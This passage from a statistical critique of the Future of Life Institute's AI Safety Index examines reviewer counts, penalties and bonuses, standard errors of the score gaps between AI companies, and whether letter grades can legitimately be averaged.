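- B+, B, C, C-, D+, D+, with a spread of 0.86
- A+, A+, A, F, F, F, with a spread of 2.30

Nobody would expect the last of these. But the first two are both plausible, and the uncertainty in the average would be more than five times as large with the second as with the first.

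If *n* grades between 0 and 4.3 average *m*, their standard deviation is at most the square root of *m* × (4.3 − *m*) × *n* / (*n* − 1). For six reviewers and an average of 2.10, this limit is 2.35, close to the standard deviation of the most extreme panel above. For an average of 0.35, it is 1.29, far above the true figure of 0.38, because the formula ignores the gaps between letter grades, which restrict the possible spread more than the formula does near the bottom of the scale.

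If FLI published the standard deviations, readers could check those too. The *GRIMMER* documentation for the scrutiny software package describes an extension of GRIM that tests whether a standard deviation is compatible with a mean and a sample size.

### A penalty of one step, or of one point

The transparency scores depended on both the reviewers' letters and whether companies answered an 85-question survey from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wanted to reward those that did. In the method section of its report, FLI writes that companies that chose not to engage received a penalty of "one grade step". In the grading sheet for reviewers, it announces an automatic deduction of "one grade point" and asks them to ignore the survey when choosing their letters.

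On the grade-point scale, a one-step drop, such as from C+ to C, is 0.3 points, while a full-point drop takes a company from a C to a D.

xAI and Zhipu AI answered the survey. OpenAI declined to cooperate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed FLI to information they had already published, and the grading sheet lists them as not having engaged with the questions. The wording in the method section therefore covers four companies. The sheet speaks of companies that "refused to send back our survey", which on a strict reading might mean OpenAI alone.

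FLI did not subtract anything from the overall scores, which for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are just the averages of the six domain scores. Either the printed transparency scores already include the penalty, or FLI never applied it. If the penalty lowered all four companies' transparency scores, their overall scores without it would have been as follows.

| Company | Printed | Without a penalty of 0.3 | Without a penalty of 1.0 |
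|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, C | 2.18, C | 2.30, on the edge of a C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, D+ | 1.60, D+ | 1.72, C- |
| OpenAI | 1.32, D+ | 1.37, D+ | 1.49, D+ |
| Meta | 0.65, F | at most 0.70, on the edge of a D- | at most 0.82, D- |

Meta's figures are upper limits because its transparency score is 0. The reviewers may well have all given it an F, in which case there was nothing left to deduct as a penalty. FLI reports that they objected strongly to how Meta's leaders dismissed concerns about extreme risks. But an average of up to 0.3, or up to 1.0, would also have ended at 0 after the deduction, so the score does not prove a unanimous F.

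The reviewers' comments weakly suggest that a full point was subtracted from Anthropic's score, rather than 0.3. FLI writes that xAI and Anthropic both stood out positively in how they communicated risks, and it also praises Anthropic for letting government institutes test its models before release. Yet Anthropic scored 1.63 for transparency and xAI 2.23. Adding back 0.3 leaves Anthropic behind xAI, at 1.93, while adding back a full point puts it ahead, at 2.63. However, the domain also covered lobbying, which could explain a higher score for xAI. Its owner, Elon Musk, had openly backed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, while Anthropic supported it only cautiously and after amendments.

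By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's method section no longer described the penalty or any other automatic deduction. It now lists survey engagement among the indicators that reviewers weigh for themselves.

### The bonus that FLI dropped

FLI also told the reviewers that it would raise the grades of xAI and Zhipu AI after averaging. It reasoned that more capable models probably pose more risk, so the leading companies should meet a higher standard. The sheet supported this with scores from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between models. Only four points separated xAI's model, at 1,248, from Meta's, at 1,252, and Meta was to get no bonus.

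When FLI dropped the bonus, it said that this did not change the ranking. Whether that is true depends on the size of the bonus, which FLI again describes in two ways: "⅓ grade step" in the instructions to reviewers and "1/3 extra point" in the method section.

A bonus of a third of a step, or about 0.1 points, would have raised Zhipu AI to 1.21 and xAI to 0.85 without changing the ranking or any letter grade. A bonus of a third of a point would have raised Zhipu AI to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32, and changed Zhipu AI's grade to a D+ and xAI's to a D. FLI's remark about the ranking therefore fits the smaller bonus.

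FLI's wording fits the larger one. If FLI uses "grade step" to mean a whole letter, such as B to C, then a grade step is the same as a grade point, and the two descriptions of the penalty would agree, as would the two descriptions of the bonus. But the penalty would be a full point, and the remark about the ranking would be wrong, unless FLI meant to add the bonus in a single domain. Either FLI used its terms loosely in two places or it made a mistake about the ranking.

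The announcement may also have affected the reviewers' grades. FLI had told reviewers that it would make allowances for smaller companies, so those inclined to do this themselves may have graded xAI and Zhipu AI more strictly than they otherwise would have. Any who did gave these companies lower grades than they intended them to receive, because FLI did not add a bonus.

### Two totals that fall short

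Neither adjustment explains why the overall scores of Zhipu AI and Meta are slightly too low. Zhipu AI's domain scores add up to 6.75, but its printed average of 1.11 implies a total of about 6.66. Meta's add up to 4.00, but its printed average of 0.65 implies a total of about 3.90. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, issued the same day, has the same overall scores, so this was not a typing error in a single document.

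The survey penalty could explain the mismatch in Meta's score. If the deduction took its transparency score to -0.1, FLI might have printed 0 but used the negative number in its calculation. The penalty doesn't explain Zhipu AI's mismatch, because Zhipu answered the survey, and a leftover bonus would have made its score too high. A different method of averaging is also unlikely, since the other four companies' scores match to the second decimal.

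Perhaps FLI calculated the overall scores before reviewers had finished changing their grades. If one of six reviewers raised a company from an F to a D- in one domain, the company's score in that domain would rise by 0.12, and an overall score that FLI forgot to update would be 0.02 too low. One such change for each company would produce exactly the printed 1.11 and 0.65, but so could other late corrections.

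## The December 2025 grades: whether a one-step gap exceeds reviewer error

In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the same letter grade even though their scores differed by 0.36, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received grades a full step apart with scores that differed by only 0.04. The lower-bound rule explains both results, but we can't tell from it whether either gap would have remained with different reviewers.

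The results chapter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) report for that edition gives every domain score to two decimals. The last row of the table, which is not from FLI, shows how many reviewers probably graded each domain, inferred from the scores.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
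| Anthropic | 3.18 | 2.43 | 2.65 | 1.22 | 2.82 | 3.74 | 2.67, C+ |
| OpenAI | 3.00 | 1.77 | 2.55 | 1.00 | 2.54 | 3.00 | 2.31, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.68 | 2.10 | 2.45 | 1.15 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.08, C |
| xAI | 1.18 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.17, D |
| Z.ai | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 1.12, D |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 1.10, D |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.74 | 1.02, D |
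| Alibaba Cloud | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 0.98, D- |
| Likely graders | 4 to 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | |

FLI writes that the five lower companies "cluster closely together" and that a substantial gap separates them from the top three. It still lists the five in order and gives one of them a different letter grade.

### How many people graded each domain

FLI had eight reviewers for this edition, and a domain score needed grades from at least three of them. The GRIM test narrows the number further. In Current Harms, the second decimal of all eight scores is 0, 3 or 7, and an average of three grades always ends in one of those digits. Six or seven reviewers could also have produced these endings, but the chance of that would be less than 1 in 200 if all possible endings were equally likely.

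Six is the only number of graders that fits the scores in Existential Safety, while either six or eight would fit in Safety Frameworks. Five is the most likely number in both Governance and Information Sharing. However, five graders could not have produced Meta's 0.85 in Information Sharing, so one of them probably did not grade Meta.

These numbers also show how far apart some reviewers must have been. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each averaged 0.55 for Safety Frameworks. If six people graded them, at least three gave an F and at least one gave a D+ or higher, because no other set of letters has the right total, so the reviewer spread was at least 0.61 for both companies. Neither had published a framework, and reviewers disagreed about how to grade a company without one, as they had in 2024.

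The spread in Existential Safety was at least 0.52 for Z.ai and Meta, but zero for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, because all six reviewers gave them an F. In Current Harms, it was at least 0.51 for xAI and at least 0.40 for OpenAI, but could have been as low as 0.17 for Google DeepMind. Half a grade point is a reasonable guess for a typical spread, but only FLI has the grades needed to measure it, as researchers have done for grant reviewers.

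### The standard error of a gap

Call the reviewer spread *s*, and assume it is the same for every company and domain. A reviewer's grade for Anthropic will then typically differ by about *s* from the average that all equally qualified reviewers would give, and the same is true of the reviewer's grade for OpenAI. If these two errors were unrelated, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) would add, and the difference between the two grades would have a variance of 2*s*².

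But a reviewer's errors for two companies are usually related, because a severe reviewer marks both down. The correlation between the errors, ρ (rho), is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ)*s*², which shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1.

Averaging over *n* reviewers divides this variance by *n*. Averaging over six domains divides it by six again, as long as the errors in one domain are unrelated to those in the others. The square root of the result is the standard error of the gap between two overall scores:

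*s* × √(2(1 − ρ) / 6*n*)

With four reviewers per domain and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is about 0.20*s*. Statisticians commonly call a gap distinguishable from zero if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good companies would end up that far apart only 5% of the time. Here the gap would have to exceed about 0.40*s*.

The gap would have to be much larger if reviewers carry their view of a company from one domain to the next. Someone who overrates Anthropic's risk assessment may also overrate its governance, perhaps because they generally trust the company. If the same four people graded all six domains and each made the same error in every domain, averaging over domains would not reduce that error. The number of domains would drop out of the formula, and the gap would have to exceed about 0.98*s*.

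When the same reviewers grade two companies, their severity cancels out of the gap between the scores but still affects each letter grade. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* (Jorgensen and Jak, 2026) makes this distinction for schools rated by their own teachers. Relative error matters when comparing two schools, while absolute error matters when comparing one school with a threshold. If every teacher rated every school, a strict teacher would not affect the ranking. But each teacher rates only one school, so a school with strict teachers will look worse than it is.

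FLI's reviewers normally grade every company in the domains they cover, so a stricter panel in December would not necessarily have changed OpenAI's place in the ranking. It could easily have lowered OpenAI's grade below a C+, though, because the company's score was only 0.01 above the cutoff.

The cancellation is imperfect, though. If a strict reviewer skips a company, that company gains on all the others, which may have happened with Meta in Information Sharing. Reviewers also can't give less than an F, which can shrink the gap between two companies. If a reviewer wants to grade both a full point lower than colleagues do, the company that colleagues give a C gets a D, but the one they give an F still gets an F.

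### Which gaps survive

The table shows the largest reviewer spread at which each gap would still be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. The reviewer counts and correlations are illustrative, because nobody outside FLI can measure the correlations.

| Gap in December 2025 | Size | *n* = 3, ρ = 0 | *n* = 4, ρ = 0.5 | *n* = 4, ρ = 0.8 | *n* = 8, ρ = 0.5 | *n* = 4, ρ = 0.5, errors repeated in all domains |
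|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind over xAI | 0.91 | 1.39 | 2.27 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic over OpenAI | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI over Google DeepMind | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| xAI over Alibaba Cloud | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Meta over DeepSeek | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek over Alibaba Cloud | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

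With a spread of 0.5, the gap between Google DeepMind and xAI exceeds reviewer error under every assumption in the table, so FLI has good grounds for separating the top three companies from the rest. The gap between DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the only one among the lower five that changed a letter grade, does not exceed reviewer error under any of the assumptions.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI exceeds reviewer error unless reviewers repeat their errors in all domains. The last column is probably too pessimistic for December, because the likely numbers of graders imply that the average reviewer covered fewer than four of the six domains. If eight reviewers had equal influence on the overall score and each repeated their errors in full, the spread would have to exceed about 0.52 to erase Anthropic's lead. That is very close to the guess of 0.5, so the lead is probably real but not certain.

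For December, assuming four reviewers per domain is slightly cautious. The formula depends on the average of 1/*n* across the domains, where *n* is the number of reviewers in a domain, and the likely numbers give the same average as having between 4.5 and 5 reviewers in every domain.

The right correlation may also differ from pair to pair. Reviewers who give credit for following Chinese regulations will tend to raise DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud together, so their errors for these two companies should be highly correlated. A reviewer who strongly values public whistleblowing policies will favor OpenAI over Google DeepMind, because only OpenAI has published one. This would lower the correlation for that pair and raise the standard error.

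The domain scores make the step between DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud look even less meaningful. The two companies had identical scores in three domains. DeepSeek was 0.20 ahead in Information Sharing and 0.20 behind in governance, so the overall gap comes from Current Harms, where three reviewers' grades added up to 5.0 for DeepSeek and 4.3 for Alibaba Cloud. If one of these reviewers had graded DeepSeek 0.6 points lower, which is usually two steps, both companies would have had a printed score of 0.98 and a D-.

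The order of the five lower companies could also be due to chance. With four reviewers per domain, a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, the highest and lowest of five equally good companies would differ by about 0.17 on average. The actual gap between xAI and Alibaba Cloud was 0.19.

The five companies still differed within individual domains. xAI scored 0.57 in Current Harms, while DeepSeek scored 1.67. Meta scored 0.85 in Information Sharing, while xAI scored 2.20. With five graders and a correlation of 0.5, the difference in Information Sharing would be distinguishable from reviewer error even if the reviewer spread were 1.5. The companies' different strengths averaged out to nearly the same overall score, so a reader can learn more from the domain scores than from the overall ranking.

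### A check that needs no guess about the spread

The gap between two companies varies from domain to domain, partly because of reviewer error and partly because the real difference between them varies. The variation therefore tends to overstate reviewer error and can serve as a rough upper estimate of it. This estimate excludes any error that reviewers repeat in all domains.

Anthropic led OpenAI in all six domains, by between 0.10 and 0.74 points, and its average lead was 0.36 points. The six leads have a standard deviation of 0.27, so the standard error of their average is 0.11. With only six values, the average must exceed 2.57 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96, to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. That threshold is 0.28 points, so Anthropic's average lead is significant.

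OpenAI led Google DeepMind in four domains and trailed in two. The standard error here is 0.18, so the overall lead would have to be about 0.47 to pass the test, and it was 0.23. The two companies may be good at different things, so failing the test does not show that the lead is due to reviewer error. But OpenAI's place above Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic's place above OpenAI, depends on FLI's decision to count all six domains equally.

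### "Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI"

FLI made the same comparison in the headline of a July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). OpenAI scored 2.10 (C) and Google DeepMind scored 1.76 (C-), a gap of 0.34. FLI's report for that edition gives these domain scores, and the last row again shows the likely number of graders.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
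|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 2.64, C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 2.10, C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.80 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.76, C- |
| xAI | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.23 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 1.23, D |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.06, D |
| Zhipu AI | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.62, F |
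| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.37, F |
| Likely graders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

Six experts served on this panel, but very few seem to have graded any one domain. In four domains, every score is a multiple of 0.05, which is always true of the average of two grades. With four graders, about half of the scores would fall between those multiples, but none of the 24 scores above zero does. The scores for Existential Safety are consistent with three graders.

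In Information Sharing, all seven scores exactly match the value of a letter grade. Either several reviewers agreed on every company, or one person graded the whole domain. FLI's summary of the domain refers to "reviewers" in the plural, which is some evidence that several people graded it, but perfect agreement on seven companies would be remarkable. FLI stated a minimum of three graders in its December report but mentioned no minimum in its July method section.

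With so few graders, the standard error of a gap is about 0.30*s*, where *s* is the reviewer spread, if the correlation is 0.5. A lead of 0.34 is then distinguishable from reviewer error only if *s* is below about 0.57. Four graders in every domain would have raised that limit to 0.85. The limit would be lower than 0.57 if reviewers repeated their errors across domains. There were apparently 12 sets of grades, an average of two per reviewer, so in that case the limit would be about 0.42 if each reviewer had equal influence.

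The Risk Assessment scores suggest that the spread in reviewers' grades in July was not small. If two people graded each company, Google DeepMind's 1.80 can only be the average of a C+ and a D+, and OpenAI's 2.20 must be the average of either a B- and a C- or an A- and a D-. The reviewers would then have been at least a full grade point apart on both companies.

But that disagreement may not have affected the gap. If the same person gave the higher grade both times, one reviewer gave OpenAI a B- and Google DeepMind a C+, while the other gave them a C- and a D+. Both then put OpenAI 0.4 points ahead, and one was simply a harsher grader. If different people gave the higher grades, one reviewer put OpenAI 1.4 points ahead and the other put it 0.6 points behind. The average lead is 0.4 in either case, so we would need each reviewer's grades to know whether both put OpenAI ahead.

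Google DeepMind's score had risen from 1.55 to 1.76 since December 2024, although the headline also suggests that the company got worse. OpenAI's score had risen faster, from 1.32 to 2.10. Hardin attributes OpenAI's gain partly to better transparency, its public whistleblowing policy and the information it shared for the Index. The whistleblowing policy probably did help, since OpenAI's governance score went from 0.25 points below Google DeepMind's to 0.70 above it.

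The largest shift was in Current Harms, which the press release does not mention as a reason. OpenAI's score there rose from 1.68 to 3.00, while Google DeepMind's stayed at 2.50. Five months later, OpenAI's had fallen to 1.77. The drop is not necessarily reviewer error, because FLI had replaced two of the robustness tests by then, and its December recommendations had urged OpenAI to do more to prevent AI-related psychosis and suicide. But a domain score that moves this much is a weak basis for a headline about one company overtaking another.

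OpenAI remained ahead in the later editions, by 0.23 in December 2025 and by 0.27 in July 2026. This makes it less likely that the July 2025 result was a fluke, but the later editions were not independent tests, because all six July 2025 reviewers served again in December and four were still on the panel in July 2026. If some of them have a lasting preference for OpenAI, it would have affected all three editions.

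### Does a panel's opinion have a standard error?

A defender of the Index could object that sampling error does not apply if a grade means only what FLI's chosen experts think.

Researchers who study ratings would say that the objection treats the reviewers as fixed instead of random. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* treats its raters as random because any of them could be swapped for others from an unlimited pool. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others*, which compares older adults' ratings with those of people answering on their behalf, treats its raters as fixed. It defines a set of raters as fixed when the set includes everyone to whom the researchers want to generalize.

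FLI's published scores do not meet that condition even for the panel itself. Only three of the eight December reviewers seem to have graded Current Harms, so their grades are a sample of what all eight would have given, though a large one relative to the panel. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the share of the panel that did not grade, which is 5/8 in Current Harms and 2/8 in Existential Safety. It lowers the standard error of a gap by only about a third when applied to the likely number of graders in each domain.

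FLI assigned domains by expertise, so the defender could fairly answer that the three were the right experts for that domain and that nobody else's opinion was relevant. In that case, the overall score is an average over six different groups, not the opinion of a single panel.

Even a fixed group of reviewers would not produce exact scores. A reviewer who thinks a company is between a C and a C+ has to choose one. If opinions are spread evenly between the letters, this rounding alone could separate two companies the reviewers consider equally good by up to about 0.05 points. The gaps between xAI and Z.ai, between Z.ai and Meta, and between DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are within that range. The same reviewers might also choose differently if they graded the same evidence again a month later.

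The objection is weakest when FLI compares editions. Jorgensen and Jak accept that survey questions can count as fixed if researchers reuse them each time, but they consider this hard to defend for raters, who are unlikely to stay the same. FLI's six domains resemble the reused questions, but its panel of reviewers has changed with every edition. When FLI gave OpenAI a downward arrow in July 2026, it was therefore comparing the opinions of two different groups.

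So the objection defends only a narrow claim, such as that the experts who graded Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2025 gave Anthropic higher grades on average. It does not show that one company's safety practices are better than another's, which is what FLI and the press use the scores to claim.

### Errors that all reviewers share

The standard error covers only disagreement between reviewers. They all work from the same grading sheets, so an error or omission in a sheet can bias all their grades in the same direction. The reviewers may then agree closely on a grade that is too high or too low, and adding more reviewers would not correct it.

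The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. Companies also decide what to disclose, so FLI may not be able to tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private. For example, FLI says it cannot assess companies' protection of model weights against theft, because they rarely disclose what they spend on it.

DeepSeek's scores show how much the evidence might matter. Its overall score rose from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 in December, the largest gain of any company. Its risk assessment score rose from 0 to 1.00, although FLI evaluated the same flagship model, R1, both times. DeepSeek did not answer the survey in either edition.

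Between the two editions, FLI changed what it told reviewers about China. In July it warned that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores, because it rewards voluntary commitments and China relies more on regulation. The July sheets contained some notes on Chinese rules. The December sheets began with a systematic explanation of Chinese laws and standards and added a summary for each domain. Zhipu AI, which FLI called Z.ai in December, had the second-largest gain, from 0.62 to 1.12.

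DeepSeek's gain may also have other causes. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had joined the panel, and more people graded each domain. FLI also reports that DeepSeek's employees had begun to speak more openly about severe risks and that the company had contributed to safety standards. But many of the Chinese rules were already in force in July, so to the extent that the new explanations raised the grades, the July scores were too low for a reason that measuring reviewer disagreement would not have revealed.

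The rise in Google DeepMind's governance score, from 1.00 in July to 1.80 in December, is harder to interpret. The company did not answer the July survey, but it answered the December one and described its internal whistleblowing policy, and FLI gave it credit for sharing those details. The missing July response may not account for the whole rise, because OpenAI answered both surveys and its governance score still rose by 0.84. FLI had also moved lobbying, for which reviewers had marked both companies down, from governance to Information Sharing. That change could explain much of the increase for both.

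Suppose that missing evidence causes errors shared by all reviewers, which shift each company's score in each domain by about 0.3 points, or one step, independently across companies and domains. These errors add 2 × 0.3² / 6, or 0.03, to the variance of the gap between two overall scores. With four reviewers per domain, a correlation of 0.5 and a reviewer spread of 0.5, a gap would then have to exceed 0.39 instead of 0.20 to pass the 95% test, so Anthropic's lead of 0.36 over OpenAI would no longer pass. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the gap would have to exceed 0.34.

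## Written A-to-F standards: whether such grades can be averaged

The reviewer spread and the standard error can be calculated only if letters can be treated as numbers, which depends on what the letters mean to the reviewers. For its first edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its reviewers a "rough grading rubric" for each domain, with a sentence or two on what an A, B, C, D or F should mean. Three researchers had published a fuller rubric for one of those domains three months earlier.

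### A rubric for safety frameworks

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way for outsiders to grade companies' published rules for handling severe risks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. FLI credits the Centre's publications as one source for the structure of its section on frameworks.

The rubric has seven criteria in three groups:

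- Effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility), and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness).
- Adherence: how hard the commitments are to meet (feasibility), how likely the company is to keep them (compliance), and whether the staff responsible have the resources and independence they need (empowerment).
- Assurance: whether outsiders can understand the commitments (transparency), and whether third parties check them (external scrutiny).

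Each criterion has two to four indicators, such as whether the company stress-tests the framework, and there are 21 indicators in all. Graders give each criterion a letter. Alaga and colleagues think grading every indicator would often take too long.

The letters run from A to F and include an E, which FLI's scale lacks. Each letter combines three judgments: how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. These judgments can disagree. For example, a small company might make an effort that matches the stakes and still leave major gaps, and no letter describes that combination.

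Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect the grades. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion. The organizers report the average grade and can add the variance and the experts' reasons. In a Delphi study, the experts first grade alone, then see everyone's grades and anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may change their grades. In an audit, the graders get access to staff and confidential documents.

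FLI's panel is closest to the survey, but it has had at most eight members and FLI does not publish the variance. A Delphi round would probably narrow the spread, but participants may move toward a prominent colleague's view instead of the best argument.

The survey proposal calls for an average grade without giving the letters any numerical values. The American grade-point scale can't supply them, because it has no E. The simplest choice would be to count an F as 0, an E as 1, and so on up to 5 for an A.

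### Why the rubric has no overall grade

Alaga and colleagues advise against giving a whole framework a single grade. They say a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, even if it earned As on the other five criteria. On the simple 0-to-5 scale, its grades would average 3.57, closer to a B than to a C. The median would be even more misleading, because it would be an A.

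The rubric comes with a table of made-up grades to show how it works. One framework in the table gets an A, two Bs, a C, two Ds and an E. The average is exactly 3.0, a C, although the framework has a D for credibility and only one of its seven grades is a C.

For anyone who still wants an overall grade, a footnote gives a formula that multiplies the weighted scores for the three groups, so one low score drags down the total. The weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount. They would have to be exponents to change the ranking.

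Multiplying also makes the ranking depend on where the scale starts. Suppose one framework gets A, A and F for the three groups and another gets three Ds. If an F counts as 0, the first framework's product is 0 and the second's is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If every letter is worth one point more, the products are 6 × 6 × 1 = 36 and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the first framework ranks higher.

### What FLI's letters stood for

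The table condenses the general descriptions by Alaga and colleagues and two of the scales that the Future of Life Institute printed in 2024.

| Letter | Alaga and colleagues, any criterion | FLI, Risk Assessment | FLI, Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully satisfied, further gains marginal | Detailed understanding of all risks, externally verified | Guarantees acceptable risk, with outside enforcement |
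| B | Mostly satisfied, minor gaps | Very rigorous in all risk domains, with external assurance | Protects society with high confidence, with robust outside oversight |
| C | Core aspects satisfied, notable gaps | Serious effort with notable limitations | Will probably protect society, with some outside oversight |
| D | Partially satisfied, major gaps | Not sufficient to gauge risk levels | Might protect society, or still in development |
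| E | Minimally satisfied, overall quality in question | (not used) | (not used) |
| F | Completely fails | Company has not seriously engaged | Cannot prevent unacceptable risk, or no plan for a framework |

FLI described only the five plain letter grades, but the grade-point scale has 13 grades. Reviewers who gave a C+ or a D- had to decide for themselves how it differed from the plain letter. For example, FLI provided no description for the D- grades that went into the three scores of 0.35 for safety frameworks.

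The grade descriptions also don't always refer to different amounts of the same thing. In Current Harms, a D means that a company's minimal efforts provide insufficient protection, while an F means its products are "outright harmful".

It is harder to find out what the letters meant in later editions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentions the grading scales in its method sections for July 2025 and July 2026 but does not quote them. The contents list for the July 2025 risk assessment sheet ends with an item called "Grading", while the July 2026 list has only the six indicators. FLI's web page for December 2025 gives numerical values for the letters but no descriptions.

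The July 2026 sheets present companies' practices alongside legal and voluntary standards, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. But the Future of Life Institute says this material is context for the reviewers and "does not prescribe grading thresholds".

### A grade that nobody gave

Suppose two reviewers grade a company's risk assessment using the 2024 descriptions. One gives it a B, for very rigorous testing with external assurance. The other gives it an F, because the company has not seriously engaged. The average is 1.5, which FLI would publish as a D+. Neither reviewer chose the nearest description, which is for a D and covers risk assessments that are insufficient to gauge risk levels.

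The D+ might be a sensible compromise for someone who must act on a single grade and trusts both reviewers equally. But it isn't the panel's description of the company. The reviewers disagree about whether the company did the work at all, and a reader would want to know that.

In December 2024, Meta scored exactly 1.50 for risk assessment and got a D+. If half of its reviewers gave one letter and half gave another, four different pairs would produce that score:

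- C- and D+
- C and D
- C+ and D-
- B and F

The first pair is close to agreement, and the last is the dispute just described. The score alone would fit any of the four pairs, but FLI's summary of the comments makes the last one unlikely. FLI notes that Meta did test for dangerous capabilities but left out threats such as autonomy and scheming, which sounds like a dispute between a C and a D.

### Why averaging needs an interval scale

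Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the distinction between ordinal and interval scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an interval scale, the only free choices are the zero point and the size of the unit. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both, but the city with the higher average stays the same. On an ordinal scale, any numbers that keep the order are allowed, so one gap can grow while another shrinks, and this can change which average is higher.

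Take three reviewers and two companies. Company X gets A, D and D. Company Y gets C, C and D.

| | Company X (A, D, D) | Company Y (C, C, D) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, with A 4, C 2, D 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 | X |
| Median | D | C | Y |
| Mean, with A 4, C 3, D 1 | 2.00 | 2.33 | Y |

The last row uses different numbers but keeps the letters in the same order. One D appears on both sides and cancels out, so X has the higher mean only if A + D is more than 2C, which means the step from C to A must be larger than the step from D to C. The grade-point scale makes it twice as large, but the letters alone don't determine the size of either step.

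The written descriptions don't settle it either. FLI's 2024 scale for safety frameworks reads almost like a list of probabilities: a D framework "might" protect society, a C framework "will probably" do so, and an A framework "rigorously guarantees" it. If we read these as chances of 30%, 70% and 99%, company X averages 53% and company Y averages 57%, so Y is ahead.

But an engineer might care more about how often a framework fails, and count each tenfold reduction in the failure rate as an equal improvement. The failure rates are 70% for a D, 30% for a C and 1% for an A. On this scale, the grades are worth 0.15, 0.52 and 2.0. Company X now averages 0.77 and company Y 0.40, so X is far ahead. Both readings are consistent with the descriptions, but they give opposite rankings.

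Sometimes one company has the higher mean under every set of values that keeps the letters in order. This is true if, when each company's grades are sorted from best to worst and compared position by position, one company is never behind and is ahead at least once. X and Y don't meet this condition, because X has the better first grade and Y has the better second one.

The order of two actual scores may also depend on how many points each letter is worth. If six reviewers graded existential safety in December 2024, xAI's 0.35 came from three D-s and three Fs, and Meta's 0.17 came from one D and five Fs. xAI scored higher because a D- was worth 0.7 points, so its three D-s added up to 2.1, while Meta's one D was worth 1.0. If a D- were worth 0.3, xAI's total would have been 0.9 and Meta would have scored higher.

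### The case for averaging anyway

Geoffrey Norman, a medical education researcher at McMaster University, defended averaging in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010). Likert items are survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Norman cited decades of studies in which standard tests based on means had nearly correct error rates, even with skewed data and small samples. In real questionnaire data, correlations calculated from the numerical scores were also almost identical to those calculated from ranks alone.

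Norman also argued that one answer may be ordinal, but a sum over many answers behaves much more like a measurement. Teachers rely on this when they add up the right answers on a multiple-choice test. FLI's overall score combines about 30 letters per company in a typical edition, so it is easier to justify averaging them than averaging the three letters behind a domain score.

Averaging the Index's grades has a further justification that many surveys lack. Most of its reviewers teach at universities, and several teach at American ones, where a B has counted as 3.0 for as long as they have been grading. The 2024 instructions also told them that FLI would average their letters. If they chose a B partly to contribute a 3.0 to the average, they were already using the letter as a number.

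This defense is weaker when reviewers follow written descriptions of each grade. A reviewer who picks the letter whose description fits best has no reason to consider how far apart the letters are. FLI's descriptions make it more likely that two reviewers mean the same thing by a C, but the more closely reviewers follow them, the less reason there is to believe that the letters are evenly spaced.

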